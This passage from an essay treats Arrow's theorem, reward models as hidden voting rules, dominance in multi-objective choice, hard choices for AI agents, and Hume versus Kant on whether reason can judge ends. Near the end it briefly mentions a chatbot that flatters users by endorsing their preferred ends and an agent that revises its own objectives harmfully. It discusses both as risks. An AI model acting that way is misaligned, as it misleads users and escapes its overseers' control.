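| Unrestricted domain | The procedure handles any combination of individual rankings | Majority voting among an odd number of people whose rankings follow a suitable pattern |
| Social ordering | The result ranks the options, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle | Majority voting among people with any rankings |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the result | A fixed order that ignores what people prefer |
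| Non-dictatorship | No one person's preferences always prevail | Letting one official decide |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result for x and y depends only on how people rank x against y | The Borda count |

With three options, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins by 7 points to 6. If the last two people then move C to the bottom of their lists, A wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

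The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting cannot produce the circle if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, on either side. Thresholds for detaining defendants probably fit this pattern, since someone who favours detention at a 10% risk will usually prefer a 30% threshold to a 60% one. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three rankings that produced the circle fit no such line.

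Another way around Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, and the numbers from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem don't help, because each person's scale is arbitrary. If Ann gains 1 unit from option A and Ben gains 1 unit from option B, the two options tie. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten describes his preferences just as well, but option B then wins. Grades such as "good" and "poor" can avoid Arrow's result, as can a common scale of welfare of the kind the economist Amartya Sen studied, but someone then has to decide that Ann's "good" is worth the same as Ben's.

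Arrow's theorem shows that every procedure for combining people's rankings of three or more options violates at least one of his conditions, so people have to decide which condition they can do without. Some writers have concluded instead that the will of the people is an illusion, which is less reasonable. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", so choosing a procedure requires another value judgment and continues the regress at a higher level. This can still be progress, because people who will never agree on a policy may agree to settle it by a vote.

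Training a chatbot on human comparisons also combines people's preferences, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explain. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. A reward model fitted to their choices scores blunt answers higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and a chatbot that maximises the reward will be blunt with everyone. If the raters instead split evenly among the three rankings that produced the circle, the reward model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although two-thirds of the raters agree on each pair. Developers may mean only to choose a training method, but they are also choosing a voting rule, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes as a "hidden ballot in the loss function".

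### What mathematics can settle without agreed weights

Mathematics can sometimes make a value judgement unnecessary. Suppose option A scores 8 on one aim and 3 on another, B scores 5 and 6, and C scores 4 and 2. Give the first aim a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the second a weight of 1 − w. The weighted scores are then 3 + 5w for A, 6 − w for B and 2 + 2w for C. C scores lower than A for every value of w, so we can reject C without deciding how much each aim matters.

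| Option | Scores on the two aims | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| C | 4 and 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

C loses whatever the positive weights are, because A and B each beat it on both aims, or "dominate" it. A committee can therefore drop C without discussing weights. A beats B when 3 + 5w is more than 6 − w, which is when w is above one half. Working out how far the weights can move before the answer changes is a form of sensitivity analysis. If the committee's members want weights of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, they can choose A without agreeing on a weight.

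The threshold of one half depends on the units. If the committee counts the second aim in half-points, A scores 8 and 6, B scores 5 and 12, and the first aim needs more than two-thirds of the weight for A to win. So the members should ask how many points on one aim are worth a point on the other, not just which aim matters more. Dominance depends on the list of aims but not on the units. If someone adds a third aim on which C does best, no option dominates C any longer.

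Using a weighted sum is a judgement too. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, which scores 6 and 4. No option dominates D, but no choice of weights ranks it first, because B beats it when w is below two-thirds and A beats it when w is above one-third. A committee that required at least 6 on the first aim and then maximised the second would choose D.

Researchers have used dominance on much graver choices, such as how to allocate donor livers. Sending a liver further can help sicker patients in distant regions, but the journey harms the organ and costs money. Bertsimas and co-authors simulated hundreds of allocation policies with historical data from the US transplant registry, and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. This showed which policies were dominated and which lay on the Pareto frontier, as the philosopher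 Kangyu Wang describes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025). The researchers left the choice among the policies on the frontier to transplant policymakers.

### Choices without a best answer

Wang thinks AI agents have a deeper difficulty with choices like the one the transplant researchers left open. One of his examples comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. Even with good estimates of what he could contribute and how his mother would fare, the student found neither option better.

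The options weren't equal either. If they had been, any small improvement to one would have settled the matter, but the chance to contribute slightly more to the war could easily have left him just as torn. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Wang reports that most who work on the subject think the difficulty would remain even with perfect information. A minority think there is always a right answer and the chooser doesn't know it.

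An agent that ranks options by a weighted sum cannot find a choice hard in this sense. For any two options, one score is higher or the scores are equal, and a small improvement to either option breaks a tie. Calculating the Pareto frontier doesn't identify hard choices either. If one aim is saving lives and the other is enjoying cake, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both lie on the frontier, but the choice between them is easy. Wang calls this failure to recognise hard choices the Identification Problem.

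He expects three problems from it. Designers who believe that no exact set of weights is correct cannot build that belief into the agent. People may distrust an agent that never hesitates, as they would have distrusted Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. And records of human choices can mislead an agent in training, because someone who picked Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked it at random, or come to prefer it only after much thought.

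Wang himself suggests a solution to the Identification Problem. The agent could contain several reasonable objective functions with slightly different weights, and treat a choice as hard when the functions rank the options differently. The table applies this to A and B with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the first aim.

| Option | Scores on the two aims | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 and 6 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
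| A | 8 and 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| A, slightly improved | 8.2 and 3.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| A, greatly improved | 9 and 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The two functions rank A and B differently. A slight improvement to A doesn't make them agree, just as it wouldn't have helped the student, but a large improvement does. Wang hasn't tested how well this would work in a real agent, and it would be slower and need more computation than a single function. Still, the example shows that the Identification Problem comes from giving an agent one complete ranking, not from optimisation itself. The designers now make the value judgement when they choose the range of weights. If they had allowed only weights from 0.55 to 0.6, the agent would have found A clearly better.

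Goodman draws the stronger conclusion that AI cannot resolve hard choices. He follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks the options in a hard choice are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. He argues that machine learning needs an objective function that reduces everything to one number, and that a number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. But a computer can store an incomplete ranking as easily as a complete one, and Wang's set of functions produces an incomplete ranking. Using a single number to guide training doesn't mean that everything the trained system represents must be a single number.

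Language models are an awkward case for both philosophers. A model's reply to a question about Lisbon and Barcelona may well be that neither is better. Wang answers that the model is playing the part of someone making a decision, since it has no holiday to enjoy. He adds that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty. But then behaviour couldn't show that a person had identified a hard choice either. His case about language models therefore rests on the claim that they don't really choose, which is harder to defend for an agent that then books the flights.

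Even an agent that recognises a hard choice may be unable to resolve it, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. For Wang, resolving a choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as people do when they reconsider their priorities, so tossing a coin doesn't count. He says no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives in this way. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but within a framework that people designed for human purposes.

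Wang treats this as a fact about current technology without trying to prove it. His argument relies too heavily on who designed the framework. Parents and schools also shape how a child will later weigh duty against family, sometimes for their own purposes, yet the adult can still deliberate. A better test would be whether the system can find reasons against its current priorities and act differently afterwards.

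### Whether reason can judge ends

These arguments continue an old dispute about what reason is for. Hume wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, people use reason to work out how to get what they want. A post from Oxford University Press (2015) explains that, on this view, people should change beliefs that don't fit the world, but their desires are beyond rational criticism. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, agreed in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), where he compared reason to a gun for hire that can serve any goal, good or bad.

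Immanuel Kant thought that reason could also judge goals. One of his examples is a man who plans to borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would be useless. The man therefore can't consistently want everyone to act as he does. Kant also held that the plan is wrong because it treats the lender merely as a tool.

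Sasha Mudd, a philosophy professor, revived the dispute in an essay for the magazine Aeon in October 2026. Science and Culture Today quotes her account of a lecture in which a well-known computer scientist said that language models optimise and get better at it with experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd considered this a restatement of Hume's view. She sides with Kant, for whom reason includes the power to ask "whether an end is worthy of us in the first place".

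Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, praises Mudd's summary of the two philosophers but disagrees with her conclusion. He adds that Hume's passions include a moral sense, which the essay leaves out. This makes Hume's position less bleak than it sounds. A follower of Hume can condemn cruelty with complete conviction and use reason to show that a desire rests on a false belief, but they can't prove to someone who feels no sympathy at all that cruelty is irrational.

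If Kant is right, the regress ends with a test that objectives must pass, not with a further objective to maximise. The test is better at rejecting objectives than at choosing among those that remain. Sartre told the story of his student partly to make this point. Kant's rule against using people merely as tools seemed to count equally against the student leaving his mother to fight and against his staying with her while others fought.

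Another answer, given by moral realists, is that some things matter whatever anyone wants. A person who pursues other people's pain for its own sake has then made a mistake, much like someone who thinks the Earth is flat. On this view, choosing an objective is a kind of discovery. If a realist knew that total happiness was all that mattered, even a court's trade-off between missed crimes and wrongful detentions would become a matter of measurement. But the realist still needs grounds for believing that only happiness matters. Calculation can show what follows from that belief and whether it conflicts with the realist's other beliefs, but it can't show that the belief is true without a moral premise.

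Most people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. The philosopher John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Dantzig did something similar when he revised his formula after it produced a menu with 200 bouillon cubes. Armstrong and Mindermann count reflective equilibrium among the philosophical proposals that are too loosely defined to give a machine a reward function. People can still use it, though two people may end up with different principles.

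Hume, Kant and the realist can all accept the regress argument, but they disagree about whether anything besides optimisation can justify the last objective in the series.

### What the regress does not show about AI

Formal optimisation cannot justify its own objective, but this does not show that an AI system cannot reason about ends, although people often conflate the two claims. The limit comes from the kind of problem being solved and holds whoever does the calculation. The nine clerks who solved Stigler's diet problem on desk calculators in 1947 could not have learned from their calculations whether minimising cost was the right aim, but they could have discussed that question among themselves.

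The Philippine Star's *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (2026), a business column inspired by Mudd's essay, starts from the point that someone else selects a machine's target and concludes that AI cannot determine which customers deserve a company's loyalty. That conclusion needs a separate argument. Developers train a language model largely by reducing its errors in predicting text, but the trained model can produce reasons for and against ranking patients by cost. Someone may doubt that this is real reasoning, but the regress is not evidence for or against it.

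Erasmus University's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports Hui's view that moral autonomy in Kant's sense, giving oneself laws on the basis of reason, is by definition impossible for a machine, because a machine always follows rules that someone else imposed. If this is true by definition, it settles how to use the word "autonomy" but not whether a machine could notice that an objective would harm people its designers had forgotten.

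Mudd contrasts a mechanical being, which is pushed along by earlier causes, with a rational one, which acts for the sake of a future it has itself imagined and proposed. Imagining the future doesn't separate the two, since a chess program also considers positions that don't yet exist. Proposing one's own end is a harder condition to meet. But if earlier causes prevent a computer from meeting it, a defender of this argument has to explain why they don't prevent a brain from doing so. Kant's answer was that people are free in a way that natural causes don't determine, but few AI researchers or neuroscientists would rely on it.

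None of these replies shows that AI systems reason well about ends. A chatbot trained on human approval may recommend whatever end the user already favours. One could check by giving it the same dilemma from users with opposite interests and seeing whether its conclusion changes. A consistent conclusion would be some evidence of judgement, but it could still be wrong.

### Whether people should keep the choice

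Even if an AI system could choose objectives well, people might have reasons not to let it. Wang points out that an agent able to revise its own objectives could make them harmful, and that people would find its decisions harder to follow. This worry is stronger for objectives than for single decisions, because a bad objective affects every decision that depends on it.

Other reasons against delegating the choice to AI would remain even if the system never made a mistake. Goodman, following Chang, thinks that in a hard choice people create new reasons by committing to an option, and that this is part of how they decide who they are. He calls it "unconscionable" to delegate to AI choices that require people to commit to an understanding of what matters. Mudd worries that people who get used to systems that predict and serve them will lose confidence in asking what ends deserve their loyalty.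 The Fields medallists expressed a similar fear about people losing practice in mathematics.

Who has the authority to choose the objective also matters. Even if an outside expert could draw up a better budget for a town than its residents would, the residents could reasonably object to losing their vote on it.

However, people often don't make the choice that these arguments are meant to protect. The Philippine Star lists growth, speed, engagement and profit as aims that companies pursue without anyone having chosen them. Goodman uses Chang's term "drifting" for this. A system that asked a company why it was pursuing growth might lead people to make more of these choices deliberately.

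Sometimes an agent has no time to ask a human. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. In such cases the agent can pick at random or try to resolve the choice itself. Picking at random is easy and perhaps fair, but it makes the agent harder to hold accountable. This objection matters only if it makes sense to hold an AI agent accountable, and Wang admits that most philosophers seem to doubt that it does.

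Keeping the choice of objective in human hands can also harm people. Health systems used cost as their target for years, and sick patients with low costs missed out on help. If an AI system had recommended a measure of illness instead, a hospital that rejected it to preserve human judgement would have continued to deny those patients help. The argument that choosing makes people who they are is therefore strongest when the choosers live with the result, as Sartre's student did, and weak when administrators choose for patients.

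The argument from authority still applies to the patients, but it supports giving them a say rather than leaving everything to the hospital. An AI system could propose several targets, explain the reasons for each and show which patients would gain or lose a place. A panel of patients could then choose one or reject them all. The choice would be theirs only if they understood the proposals and had the power to reject them.
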